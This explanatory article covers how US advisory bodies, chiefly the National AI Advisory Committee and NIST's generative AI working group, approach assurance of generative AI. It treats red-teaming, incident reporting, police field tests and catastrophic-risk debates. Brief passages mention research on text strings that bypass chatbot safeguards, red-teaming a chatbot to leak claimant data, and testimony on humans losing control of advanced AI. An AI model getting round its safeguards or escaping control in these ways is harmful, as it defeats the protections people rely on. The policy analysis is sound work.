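# Assurance of generative AI in government advisory committees

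## What advisory committees do and what assurance means

An advisory committee is a group of people, most of them from outside government, who make recommendations to an official who then decides. Governments use such committees when their own staff lack the knowledge or when the public might distrust a decision that officials made alone. Their subjects range from childhood vaccines to earthquake science. In recent years, committees in the United States, Australia and the European Union have taken up generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, sound, video or code from patterns learned in data. Usually an agency wants to know whether a system is safe enough to release, buy or approve, and what evidence would justify doing so. Assurance is the work of gathering and judging that evidence, so that people who did not build the system can justifiably rely on it.

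A committee's report normally contains findings, which are what the members believe is true, and recommendations, which are what they think the government should do. If a committee finds that a model often gives wrong dosage advice and recommends that hospitals not let patients use it unsupervised, readers can accept the finding but reject the recommendation.

### Committees, regulators, standards bodies and testing institutes

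A regulator has legal power that an advisory committee lacks. The US Food and Drug Administration can keep a medical device off the market, while the committees that advise it can only recommend doing so. A standards body writes agreed specifications and measurement methods, such as ISO/IEC 24027, which covers ways to measure bias in AI systems. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

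Government testing institutes run tests themselves. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, in 2023. The US counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) described as an independent division of the Commerce Department whose officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The same Associated Press story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), called the center tiny and said it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Scale AI built a chemistry benchmark called DualChem in partnership with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's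 measurement agency, has a separate program that grades models on exclusive data, Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. Exclusive data helps because developers cannot train a model on questions that nobody outside the program has seen.

Testing a model does not give the tester the power to stop its release. In August 2026, the White House finalized a framework for testing the most advanced models, but the framework is voluntary. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported the following month that the White House had not published it.

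Members of an advisory committee mostly read what other people have measured, question them about it, and write a collective judgement. The committee doesn't have the regulator's power or the institute's laboratory. The value of its judgement depends heavily on who the members are, what they get to see, and whether outsiders can follow their reasoning. In the United States, a single statute governs much of this.

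### The Federal Advisory Committee Act, step by step

Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, recount that Congress passed the Act in 1972, after committees had multiplied and their workings were neither consistent nor open. They counted 1,021 committees under the Act in fiscal year 2023, 58% of them required by statute. The Act's opening findings in the U.S. Code (2024) include the principle that committees "should be advisory only". The General Services Administration (GSA) writes the detailed rules, which it rewrote in December 2025 as part of a broader deregulatory overhaul, published as *Federal Management Regulation* (2025). The current text is in eCFR's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025).

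The Act applies when the President or an agency sets up or controls a group to obtain its advice and at least one member is not a regular federal employee. It does not apply when officials want individual opinions, so an agency can hear from a dozen AI executives at a private roundtable as long as it does not turn them into a group that meets regularly and makes collective recommendations.

Under the U.S. Code, an advisory committee may not meet or take any action until the agency files its charter. An agency head who wants to create a committee must consult GSA, explain in writing why the committee is essential and why the agency cannot get the advice elsewhere, and publish a notice at least seven days before filing the charter. The written justification is not required for committees that Congress or the President orders. The charter states the committee's purpose, the official to whom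 it reports, its expected cost and the likely number of meetings. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024) put the running cost of that committee at about $750,000 a year, plus the equivalent of two full-time staff.

Under the U.S. Code, an advisory committee ends after two years unless the President or the agency renews it or Congress sets a different term. Congress exempted the National AI Advisory Committee from this limit in a separate title of the Code. Although the committee still exists in law, its NIST web page, *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, showed no scheduled meetings in July 2026.

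Each committee has a designated federal officer, a government employee who must call or approve every meeting, must attend all of it and may adjourn it in the public interest. The officer also approves the agenda, unless the committee advises the President. This arrangement keeps a committee within the law and its charter, but it also gives the agency receiving the advice some control over when the committee meets and what it discusses. To offset this, agency heads must have procedures to ensure that the advice reflects the committee's independent judgement, free of inappropriate influence from the appointing authority or any special interest.

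Membership must be "fairly balanced" in its points of view and suited to the committee's functions. Until the 2025 rewrite, agencies creating a committee at their own discretion had to submit a membership balance plan. Now they state their selection criteria in the written justification and should consider which groups the advice might affect. Each member's legal status also matters. A special government employee serves as an individual expert for no more than 130 days in a year, and must disclose financial interests and avoid conflicts. A representative speaks for an outside group, such as an industry or a union, and the government expects representatives to be biased. As Stuessy and Marchsteiner explain, agencies do not review representatives for conflicts of interest, because the conflict-of-interest statutes cover only regular and special government employees. An engineer from an AI company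 could in principle serve in either capacity, so a reader of the committee's report would want to know which.

The agency must announce each meeting in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, at least seven calendar days ahead, down from 15 before the rewrite. Anyone may attend and file a written statement, but the public may speak only if the agency's guidelines allow it. An agency head can close all or part of a meeting by giving written reasons under the Government in the Sunshine Act, a federal open-meetings law. The act's exemptions include trade secrets, which could easily cover a developer's unpublished test results. Every meeting, open or closed, needs detailed minutes, which the chairperson must certify within 90 days.

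A committee's voting rules and quorum come from its own statute, charter or bylaws, because neither the Act nor the regulation sets them. The National AI Advisory Committee's charter sets the quorum at a simple majority of the members who have no conflict of interest in the matter, or exactly half if the membership is an even number. Deliberation can be brief. In an agenda from NIST (2024), the same committee allotted 50 minutes of a one-hour meeting to a draft report for the incoming administration.

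Subcommittees and working groups do most of the drafting for the full committee. The Federal Advisory Committee Act's requirements generally do not apply to these smaller groups as long as they report only to the parent committee. GSA's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2001) reasons that the requirements apply in full to advisory committees and not at all to other groups. A smaller group loses the exemption, and must open its own meetings to the public, if it advises an official directly or if the parent committee adopts its text without further deliberation. The full committee must therefore discuss the group's work for the exemption to hold. That discussion may also be the public's first chance to hear the reasoning behind a technical recommendation, and by then the members who wrote it may have been working on it for months.

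The official who receives a committee's advice is free not to follow it. When a committee that advises the President issues a public report, the President or a delegate must tell Congress within a year what happened to its recommendations. The regulation sets no similar deadline for committees that advise agencies.

### The assurance chain

The term "assurance" comes from accountancy and spread to cyber security and quality management before AI. *Introduction to AI assurance* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2024), a British government guide, defines it as measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system, with the aim of "justified trust", meaning trust based on reliable evidence. Assurance has five connected parts: a requirement, a claim that the system meets it, evidence for the claim, an independent judgement of the evidence, and a decision.

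A state welfare agency might want to put a chatbot on its website to answer questions about food assistance. It could require that the chatbot answer no more than one eligibility question in 100 wrongly, never reveal one claimant's data to another, and refer unusual cases to a caseworker. A requirement that "the chatbot must be accurate" would be too vague to test. The vendor then claims that version 3 of the chatbot, working from the agency's rulebook of July 1, meets the requirement in English and Spanish, which does not cover version 4 or answers in Vietnamese.

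For evidence on the first part, caseworkers put 1,000 eligibility questions to the chatbot and find six wrong answers, well within the limit. An assessor with no stake in the sale must then judge how well this result supports the claim, including whether the questions came from real callers or the vendor, and whether the errors were spread evenly across groups. If all six errors were among 40 questions from people with disabilities, the error rate for that group is 15%, a problem the overall rate doesn't show. Finally, the head of the agency decides whether to launch the chatbot, restrict it, send it back or drop it. Even if the assessor finds the claim well supported, the agency may refuse the chatbot, perhaps because caseworkers could do the job better for the same money.

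A committee can propose the requirement, say how much evidence would be enough, or judge the evidence on a particular system. The only part it cannot do is make the decision, because the Act reserves that to officials.

The common methods of assurance apply at different points in the chain. An evaluation, such as the 1,000 questions, measures what a model or system does under stated conditions. A benchmark is an evaluation with fixed tasks and a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. A sociotechnical evaluation also covers users, organisations and social effects, so here it would check whether claimants understood the answers and whether caseworkers received more or fewer calls. All of these methods supply evidence, usually before release.

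In red-teaming, people or programs act as adversaries and search for harmful or faulty behaviour, for instance by trying to get the chatbot to reveal another claimant's address. One success disproves the claim that the chatbot never reveals such data, but a failed search shows only that this team did not find a way with the skills and time it had.

In an audit, an examiner checks records, practices and test results against set criteria. Audits mainly serve the judgement link, although some, such as bias audits, also produce new measurements. A field test is a trial in the setting where the system will be used, for example in two county offices for three months, and it can turn up questions that no test writer thought of. Adverse event reports come after the decision and record harm or near-harm, such as a family missing a month of food assistance because of a wrong answer. They can reveal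 that a claim everyone accepted at launch is false, which an agency would otherwise have little way of finding out.

In practice, the chain is commonly weakened by assurance firms' lack of access to information and by a shortage of agreed standards. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) notes that developers and deployers can assure their own systems, but that outside firms are especially important for independent checks. Those firms often cannot get the information they need, partly because clients fear exposing commercial secrets. On standards, in the words of the British guide of 2024, "without standards we have advice, not assurance." A year and a half later, the UK government still described technical standards for AI as developing. It put off certifying assurance methods and accrediting assurance firms (formally checking that a firm is competent and impartial)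 because it considered the market too immature, and it warned that certification might suggest a consensus that does not exist. Where there is no standard, a committee has to rely partly on its own judgement, and it should then explain how it decided what was acceptable.

### Why generative AI is harder to assure

Unlike the chatbot, an older program that calculates a family's benefit takes a few numbers, such as income and household size, and the law fixes the right output for each combination. Testers can work out the correct answers in advance and concentrate on the thresholds where mistakes are likely. In favourable cases they can use formal verification, a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification for every permitted input.

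The chatbot accepts any text. Language models handle text in small units called tokens, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about 10<sup>94</sup> different sequences of 20 tokens are possible. Nearly all are gibberish, but those that make sense still far outnumber any test set. The sensible ones include misspelled questions, questions in two languages and questions that rest on a false assumption. Testers can therefore try only a sample, which raises statistical problems.

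The chatbot's outputs also vary, because a language model typically picks each token at random from a set of weighted possibilities. The same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. If the chatbot gets a question wrong one time in 50, a single trial will miss the fault 98% of the time. Scoring is also less certain than with the calculator, because a good answer can take many forms and two caseworkers may disagree about whether a vague one is misleading.

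The range of uses is another difficulty. The agency bought the tool to answer questions about food assistance, but claimants will also ask it to draft an appeal, translate a letter from a landlord or say whether applying could affect their immigration status. The underlying model can attempt all of these, but neither the requirement nor the test covered them. The agency can block some uses, but it then needs to test the blocking.

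US guidance has leaned towards managing risk because there is no complete specification to check a system against. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, first published in January 2023, divides the work into four functions. Govern covers policies, responsibilities and accountability, and it runs through the other three. In the example, the agency names the person who can switch the chatbot off. Under Map, an organisation sets out the context, the intended uses, the people the system may affect and how it could harm them. Under Measure, it chooses tests and metrics and tracks the results over time. Under Manage, it ranks the risks, decides how to treat each one, and plans for incidents and for taking the system out of service. The framework does not prescribe how much risk is acceptable, so an agency that follows every part of it must still decide whether one wrong answer in 100 is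 too many.

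## The US National AI Advisory Committee

The National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) advises the US President and the National AI Initiative Office, a unit of the White House science office. Congress called for the committee in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, passed as part of a defence authorization law. According to NIST, which supplies the committee's staff, the Secretary of Commerce sets it up after consulting the director of the science office, the Director of National Intelligence and the heads of the Defense, Energy, State and Justice Departments.

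The act lists 13 subjects for advice, which NAIAC (2025) reprinted in a report to the incoming Trump administration. Most concern competitiveness, research funding and the workforce. Two bear directly on assurance: whether the federal AI initiative deals adequately with safety, security and ethical issues, and how the government should oversee AI systems and assign responsibility when they break the law. The list, which Congress wrote almost two years before the release of ChatGPT, doesn't mention generative AI or testing, so the committee had to fit both under the listed subjects.

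### Members and working groups

The Commerce Department appointed 27 members in April 2022. Government Technology counted 26 the following spring, and a federal membership page, *National AI Advisory Committee*, lists 25 of the original appointees, two of whom left in early 2024. Miriam Vogel, who runs the nonprofit EqualAI, was chair, and James Manyika of Google was vice chair. The other members included a co-founder of Anthropic, executives from Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, university researchers, and the head of the AFL-CIO labour federation's technology institute.

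In its first year the committee had five working groups, on trustworthy AI, research and development, the workforce, competitiveness, and international collaboration. It put nearly all its advice into one annual report, delivered in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release. In June, NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Releases First Report* announced nine new focus areas, including "Generative and NextGen AI: Safety and Assurance". The others were AI futures, work, regulation and executive action, education and engagement, rights-respecting AI, international affairs, procurement, and the economy. The committee also planned to look for ways to work on short time frames.

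The committee responded mainly by writing shorter documents and meeting more often. NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) describes public sessions in nearly every month and a new range of findings, recommendations and statements, many only a few pages long. NIST's *NAIAC*, an archive list from January 2025, includes 19 documents with recommendations and 14 that it labels "non-decisional", among them guides, statements, records of hearings and standalone findings.

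By April 2024 the committee had returned from the nine areas to five working groups: AI futures, work, education, international collaboration, and Safety, Trust, and Rights. Generative AI no longer appeared in any title. The Safety, Trust, and Rights group covered methods for evaluating AI safety, audits, impact assessments, privacy and workers' rights. Its chairs were Janet Haven of the research institute Data & Society, Daniel Ho of Stanford and Christina Montgomery of IBM. Putting model testing and civil rights in one group probably influenced the committee's later work on safety, which treats discriminatory benefits systems and models that could help make a weapon as parts of the same subject.

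### From briefing to vote

The committee usually began work on a document with a public briefing, where outside experts spoke and answered members' questions. A working group then wrote a draft, which the full committee discussed and voted on. This process is easiest to follow in the Law Enforcement Subcommittee, which Congress required and which sends its advice to the President through the full committee. Unlike most subcommittees, it holds its own meetings in public under the Federal Advisory Committee Act.

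On 5 April 2024 the subcommittee considered three drafts from its working groups, including one on testing police AI tools in the field. NAIAC's *Law Enforcement Subcommittee Meeting Minutes* (2024) record that the meeting lasted 83 minutes. Six members attended and three were absent, and all six voted for every item put to a vote. The discussion changed the field-testing draft, which offered three options for getting state and local police to run field tests. Members noticed that the third option would impose a requirement without funding, so they set it aside and approved the two that offered support.

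A member of the public emailed during the meeting to ask whether the recommendations on documenting AI tools should extend to the intelligence agencies. The subcommittee reviewed the comment after the meeting, and so after the votes.

The field-testing draft then went to the full committee as NAIAC's *Field Testing of Law Enforcement AI Tools* (2024), dated July and marked "pre-decisional". The committee approved it unanimously, according to FedScoop's *Law enforcement agencies need standardized AI field testing, presidential advisers say*. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, dated the approval to 4 September, five months after the subcommittee's vote.

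### Generative systems behind the frontier

NAIAC made its first assurance proposals in October 2023. That July, several AI companies had made voluntary commitments to the White House on testing and sharing information about risks, but the commitments covered only future models more powerful than the best then available. *Generative AI Away from the Frontier* (2023) addressed the remaining models, which people were already using. Its examples included Llama 2, Meta's openly released language model. The committee worried that these models might give people dangerous information, expose private information or produce harmful content quickly. It stressed that the size of these risks was largely unknown.

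The committee divided the systems by how freely outsiders could access them. A company that keeps a model on its own servers may know much about its risks from internal red-teaming and outside audits, but it rarely shares the results, so the assurance chain may have evidence that no independent judge can see. For these systems, the committee recommended that the White House encourage companies to extend their commitments to older and smaller models, according to risk.

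Anyone can modify an openly released model, and a malicious user may be able to remove its safeguards, so a test of the original version may not hold for the version in use. The people who know most about adversarial testing work at companies, where legal and technical obstacles can keep them from working on open models. Universities and civil society groups can work with the models more easily but often lack the experience. The committee recommended that NIST bring these groups together to build test environments, measurement systems and tools that could handle many variants of one base model.

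Much of this was a research program, and the committee admitted that nobody yet knew how to build the testing framework it wanted. It left the scope of the assessments open so they could adapt to new risks, and conceded that no clear line separates frontier models from others. It also set no level of risk at which a company should test an older model, and because the commitments were voluntary, each company would in practice have chosen its own level.

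The division by access still seems to me a sound starting point, though access comes in degrees. A company may let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) without releasing it, and a customer's version can then behave differently from the one the company tested.

### A response team and a reporting system

In the same month, the committee proposed a permanent team to handle AI incidents. NAIAC's *Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems* (2023) argued that existing efforts, such as a public database of AI incidents and a large red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacker conference, were useful but piecemeal. No institution connected the companies that sell AI with the organisations that deploy it and the people who use it.

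The committee wanted the Commerce Department to lead an AI Lead Rapid Response Team, with support from agencies such as Defense or Energy. It modelled the proposal on the Computer Emergency Response Team, which the US Defense Department's research agency set up in the 1980s to deal with attacks on the early internet. The agency placed that team in an existing federally funded research centre and had basic capabilities running within months. An existing research centre would also host the AI team, because it could handle classified material and companies' confidential information.

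The team would keep a current list of alerts and incidents, which might include a circulating deepfake video or a system that leaks users' data. It would help producers test their systems and sort them by risk, work on standards, help train federal employees, identify research needs and cooperate with other countries. Some risks, such as AI's effect on the stability of financial markets, would need longer study.

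The proposal named no host, budget or staffing level. Companies would have had no duty to tell the team anything, and the team would have had no power to make them fix a fault. The cybersecurity model fits some AI failures better than others. The committee cited research on strings of text that, when added to a request, bypass the safeguards of many different chatbots. A central alert makes sense there, because one weakness affects many vendors. But a security team can often finish its work once the vendor has patched the faulty code, whereas it may take a long study just to establish that a hiring model wrongly favours some applicants.

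Such a team would need a steady supply of reports, and in November 2023 the committee recommended a pilot system for collecting them. According to the summary in the *Year-Two Insights Report*, developers, deployers and users could report harmful events that occurred after a system's release. The committee reasoned that advanced models were hard to regulate well because their risks were poorly understood.

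*Adverse Event Reporting for AI*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, makes a fuller case. Private companies hold most of the information about how AI systems perform in use. Social media companies held similar information about their platforms but had no duty to report harms systematically, so policymakers learned of many problems only after they had become crises. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) cites the committee's proposal as an example of reporting that aims to uncover new risks. Incident reports can also help developers prevent a repeat of the same harm, show whether a safeguard works and help insurers price risks. These purposes call for different designs. To discover a new kind of harm, an agency might accept a vague report from anyone, whereas an insurer needs consistent definitions and some idea of how often people used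 the system, because fifty reports about a chatbot suggest a much higher rate of harm if it has a thousand users than if it has ten million.

The recommendation, at least in summary form, does not specify which of these purposes reporting would serve, which agency would collect the reports, how serious an event would have to be, or whether reporting would be mandatory.

### Advice on the AI Safety Institute

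NIST launched the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, together with a consortium of companies, universities and civil society groups that would contribute voluntarily. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued a few days earlier, had set short deadlines for guidance the institute would have to produce. NAIAC's *Implementation of the NIST AI Safety Institute* (2023) warned in December against relying too heavily on volunteers. The committee argued that the institute should lead sensitive and essential research itself because it belonged to a neutral federal agency.

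That required money for full-time researchers, computing and support staff. For comparison, the committee cited the initial £100 million Britain had announced for its own institute, the National Center for Atmospheric Research's budget of about $100 million, and the National Institutes of Health, which spends 83% of its budget on outside grants and 11% on its own researchers. These comparisons suggest that the committee wanted about $100 million a year, but it did not request a specific amount. In January 2025 the committee put the institute's budget at about $10 million, although it had already recorded this recommendation as implemented.

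The committee suggested nine areas of work, including red-teaming, standards for authenticating AI-generated content, an auditing framework, and a protected channel for companies to share information about adverse events. It also wanted an "observatory", where rotating outside experts and permanent staff would track advances in AI and new uses of it. It did not rank the nine areas, so an institute with a tenth of the money would have had to decide for itself what to drop. It also did not address how the institute would get access to a company's model before release, which much of the testing would require.

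### The AI Safety findings of May 2024

On 5 March 2024 the committee heard from 15 experts on two panels. The first panel discussed what "safety" should cover. Its speakers included Deborah Raji, an AI auditing researcher at Mozilla; Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist; Chris Inglis, the former National Cyber Director; and Chris Meserole, who ran the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. The second panel discussed methods and how organisations apply them. Its speakers included William Isaac of Google DeepMind; Angela Jiang of OpenAI; Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology; and Hoda Heidari of Carnegie Mellon University, who studies red-teaming.

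Six members of the Safety, Trust, and Rights group then drafted NAIAC's *AI Safety* (2024), which a quorum of the full committee approved. The committee based its three findings on the panellists' statements and published research, and ran no tests of its own. The document's footnotes usually identify which speaker or paper supports a claim, so readers can check how much of the document relies on one or two people.

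The first finding is that safety depends on where and how people use a system as well as on the model. The committee quoted an essay by Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor titled "AI safety is not a model property". A language model might write a polite email asking an employee to confirm account details. The sender could be the company's IT department or a thief, and the model usually has no information to distinguish them. Testing the model alone cannot settle whether producing the email was safe, because that also depends on who sends it, who receives it and what protections the recipient's employer has.

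Panellists described other ways harm can arise without an obvious technical error. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, pointed out that people may trust a system too much to notice its mistakes, and that automated targeting in war could distance operators from the consequences of their actions. Raji and Joshua Kroll of the Naval Postgraduate School cited older disasters, including the Quebec Bridge collapse of 1907 and Chernobyl, in which organisational failures mattered as well as engineering ones.

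The argument works well for harms like these, but it is weaker when a capability would be dangerous almost anywhere. If careful testing shows that a model cannot give useful help with making a biological weapon, an assessor can rule out that danger without studying every office and school that might use the model. However, a model that can give such help may still be safe in a locked laboratory. Tests of the model can therefore sometimes rule out a risk, while assessors need context to judge how serious any remaining risk is. The committee's position allows for this because it wanted technical and sociotechnical evaluations together.

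In its second finding, the committee called for more empirical research. It cited a count by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory that found AI safety made up only 2% of AI research. The committee also said that red-teaming lacked agreed practices and standards for disclosing results.

The committee's third finding is that safety methods need to be more varied. It reported that 86% of evaluations of generative AI focused on what the system could do, and few examined how people interact with it or how it affects society. The figure comes from *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, which Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind posted in October 2023. Isaac, who testified in March, was a co-author. The committee cited both the paper and his statement, so the two citations amount to one source.

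The number describes the evaluations that the researchers could find in 2023. It should not be used for the present, because both the models and the testing methods have changed a great deal. Even for 2023, the count gives a small benchmark the same weight as a year-long study in hospitals, and it cannot include tests that companies kept private. The committee's witnesses disagreed about what companies were doing. The committee cited the journalist Julia Angwin for reporting that had found little evidence of companies evaluating their models for societal safety, but in a footnote it referred readers to Jiang's statement for the opposing view.

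The committee recommended that the AI Safety Institute develop standards covering near-term and long-term risks, simple automated systems and frontier models, and technical failures and effects on society. It also wanted substantial federal funding for research, especially on sociotechnical evaluation. It suggested controlled tests with human users, pilot projects, staged releases, and studies of a system's effects before and after release. But it did not say how many of these a developer should complete before releasing a model, or what result should stop a release. The recommendations would help an agency official decide what to ask before buying a chatbot, but not how to rank the answers.

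### How much weight to give catastrophic risks

The May findings called the evidence for catastrophic risks from AI "for now, largely speculative", citing Narayanan and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University. The findings also counted preparation for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers as part of AI safety. The committee had been trying to hold both positions since the previous summer.

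In August 2023 NAIAC heard from Francesca Rossi of IBM and from Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent computer scientists who warn that humans could lose control of advanced AI. NAIAC's *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (2023), which drew on that hearing, reported that experts disagreed about which risks were likely, when they might arrive and whether any were existential. It included experts' proposals for licensing certain systems, mandatory "kill switches", and classified research on how to respond to a loss of control, but made no recommendations of its own.

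The committee was more definite in a separate statement that October, writing that arguments about existential risk "should not detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks of AI" or crowd out discussion of AI's benefits. In its paper on off-frontier models, also from October, the committee expressly took no position on whether an AI system might itself threaten humanity.

The disagreement is partly about evidence. Those who would give catastrophic risks less weight can point to people whom faulty AI systems have already harmed, and ask why the government should spend scarce testing money on events that nobody has observed. Their opponents can reply that some disasters happen without precedent, so a lack of past cases is little reassurance. The committee's second finding gives this reply some support. If the science of measuring AI's effects is as undeveloped as the committee found,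 weak evidence for a risk may mean either that the risk is small or that nobody has yet looked for it properly.

The choice of witnesses also mattered. Bengio and Russell appeared at the hearing behind the 2023 findings but not on the March 2024 panels, which included Narayanan and Venkatasubramanian. The "largely speculative" judgement was based on the evidence in May 2024, so it cannot settle how much weight a committee should give these risks after more capable models have come out.

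### Field tests for police AI

The committee's last and most detailed assurance procedure was for police tools, many of which are not generative. Police departments often have to rely on tests that vendors ran under controlled conditions and that no outsider has checked, so they may trust a poor tool or reject a useful one. A March 2024 memo from the White House budget office already required federal agencies to run real-world tests of AI that affects rights or safety, but there was little guidance on how to do it. The final version of NAIAC's *Field Testing of Law Enforcement AI Tools* (2024) supplied a checklist.

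A department begins by describing the tool, its intended uses and the limits on them, such as the kinds of crime officers may not use it for. It then sets a baseline by asking what officers would do without the tool. Next it chooses the strongest test method it can manage. The committee ranked six methods, shown here from weakest to strongest.

| Method | What the department needs | Main weaknesses |
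|---|---|---|
| Matched case study | A similar case without the tool | Very few cases; outside influences |
| Before-and-after test | Data from before the tool arrived | Other changes over the same period |
| Difference-in-differences | The same data from a place without the tool | The two places may differ |
| Staggered rollout | Different starting dates in different precincts or departments | Effects may spill over between them |
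| Randomised controlled trial | Random assignment of cases or officers | Spillover; ethical limits |
| Blind randomised trial | Officers who cannot tell whether advice came from the tool | Blinding may fail |

The tests are ranked this way because crime and policing change for many reasons besides new software. Suppose a city adopts a tool and the share of violent crimes that its police solve rises from 40% to 48%. A before-and-after test would attribute all eight percentage points to the tool. If a similar city without the tool went from 41% to 46% over the same period, a difference-in-differences test would subtract those five points and leave three. That estimate could still be wrong if, say, only the first city had hired more detectives. Random assignment handles this problem better because it should spread detectives and other influences roughly evenly between the groups with and without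 the tool.

The committee warned that small samples can make any of these methods useless. On the usual statistical assumptions, a simple randomised trial needs about 1,500 cases in each group to reliably detect a rise from 40% to 45% in the share of cases solved. Many small police departments would need years to record that many violent crimes. This is a good reason to run trials across several departments, which the committee wanted the government to fund.

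The checklist separates measures of each use, such as false alarms, from measures of the whole system, such as arrests of innocent people. It asks departments to compare error rates across demographic groups and to consider lost privacy, officers' time and public trust. As an example of a system measure, the committee cited a study of Miami's Real Time Crime Center, in which cases that received the centre's help had 66% better odds of being solved than similar cases without it. Odds are easily mistaken for probabilities, but if police would otherwise solve 40% of such cases, 66% better odds would raise the share solved to about 53%.

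Accuracy can be difficult to measure in the field. The committee gave the example of a tool for detecting weapons hidden in bags. The developer knows which bags contain weapons during training, but police using the tool find out only by searching, where the law allows it. If they search mainly the bags the tool flags, they will count its false alarms but miss most of the weapons it failed to detect.

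The document also mentions generative software that writes reports from body-camera footage, and suggests hours of police work as the unit of analysis. Measuring hours would show whether the software saves time, but not whether it invents details. Detecting invented details would require comparing a sample of the reports with the footage, and the checklist gives no procedure for doing so.

The committee wanted the budget office to recommend this kind of testing to federal police agencies and to require them to publish their plans and results, even for tools they decided not to adopt. An agency could skip the test if another had already tested the tool under the same use policy and in "substantially similar conditions", which the committee did not define. The committee also set no passing score. The document covered the Map and Measure functions of NIST's risk framework and expressly left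 out Manage, under which an agency decides what to do about the results. It advised agencies considering retesting to think about how quickly a tool was likely to improve or get worse, but it gave no interval and did not automatically require a new test after a software update.

### The 2025 report and the committee since

On 28 January 2025, eight days after President Trump's inauguration, the committee voted to approve a draft report for the new administration, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025). The report covered ten areas, from small business to law enforcement. In it, the committee argued for AI safety largely on economic grounds, saying that without assurances and benchmarks, investors and users would not trust AI enough for the market to thrive. The committee also tied its advice to Trump's first-term policies.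 It credited him with signing its founding act in December 2019, but Congress enacted that act on 1 January 2021, over his veto of the defence bill that contained it.

The committee revived several earlier ideas in new forms. It again asked for more money for the AI Safety Institute, and it proposed a global network of AI response teams. It also suggested an expert panel on AI in education, modelled on the FDA's advisory committees, to help schools judge whether tools were safe and effective.

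The main new proposal was a shared system for evaluating the AI models that federal agencies use. It followed the example of FedRAMP, a program that lets agencies reuse one another's security reviews of cloud services. Officials could test AI models on common public tasks, such as applying for veterans' benefits or filing taxes, so that each agency would not have to start from nothing. But the committee had found eight months earlier that safety depends on context. A model that handles tax questions well for one agency may do badly with another's rules and users. The report did not explain which results agencies could share and which tests they would have to repeat.

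Most of the original members' terms ended in April 2025. The *National AI Advisory Committee* page lists four later appointees whose terms run to September 2027, including Aneesh Chopra, a former US chief technology officer. The listed terms of the Law Enforcement Subcommittee's members ended in March 2026.

In July 2026, NIST's page on the committee listed no scheduled meetings or current members, but invited readers to request a membership list by email. The lack of scheduled meetings does not show that the committee had been abolished, and NIST was still accepting nominations for both the committee and the subcommittee. NIST wrote that members might have to advise on subjects from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, including innovation, infrastructure and international diplomacy.

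## NIST's public working group on generative AI

In June 2023 NIST, which staffs the National AI Advisory Committee, also tried a more open way of getting advice. Anyone with relevant expertise could fill in a form by 9 July to volunteer for its Public Working Group on Generative AI, whose members would work together in an online workspace. NIST (2023) announced the group on the day it publicised the appointed committee's first report.

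NIST gave the group three tasks. The group would first help write a profile, a guide that applies the AI Risk Management Framework to a particular technology or setting. It would then support NIST's work on testing and measurement, including the agency's part in the 2023 DEF CON hacker conference. In the longer term, it would look for ways to use generative AI on problems in health, the environment and climate. The first task led to the Generative AI Profile, which NIST published in July 2024 as NIST AI 600-1.

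### From volunteers to a NIST text

When the draft profile came out, CIO Dive reported that the group had 2,500 members. That is more than 90 times as many as the appointed committee had at its start. Neither NIST's announcement nor the profile gives a membership figure or shows how many members contributed.

The group limited itself to four subjects: governance, content provenance, testing before deployment, and incident disclosure. Nine people from NIST led the work. NIST's profile, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), credits the group as a whole and names eight NIST staff members and guest researchers as contributors. NIST's editorial board approved the text, and neither the announcement nor the profile mentions a vote by the members. The profile therefore states NIST's position, and readers cannot tell how many of the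 volunteers agreed with it.

NIST had already planned the profile when President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required it by 26 July 2024. In the slide presentation *AI Innovation Lab*, NIST's chief AI adviser, Tabassi (2024), lists the steps that followed. NIST asked the public for information in December, closed that request in February and published a draft in April. It took comments on the draft until 2 June, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, and released the final version on the day of the deadline.

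That left NIST less than eight weeks to deal with the comments. The number of suggested actions fell from more than 400 in the draft to 212 in the final version. The profile does not explain which actions NIST dropped or merged, or why.

### The four subjects

On governance, NIST suggested that organisations review the risk levels they already assign to software, write policies on acceptable use, and take particular care with models they buy, for instance by asking the supplier for a list of software components.

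Content provenance is the record of where content came from and how people have altered it. Watermarks, digital fingerprints and metadata (information attached to a file) can help establish it. These techniques are useful against a deepfake video but much less useful against a false sentence. A watermark on an answer from the food-assistance chatbot described earlier would show that a model wrote the answer, but not whether the family qualifies for help.

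NIST wrote that existing pre-deployment tests may be inadequate or a poor match for the setting where people will use the system. For example, a model that does well on a professional licensing exam is not necessarily reliable in that profession. NIST suggested supplementing these tests with surveys and focus groups, field tests, and red-teaming by experts, members of the public or both.

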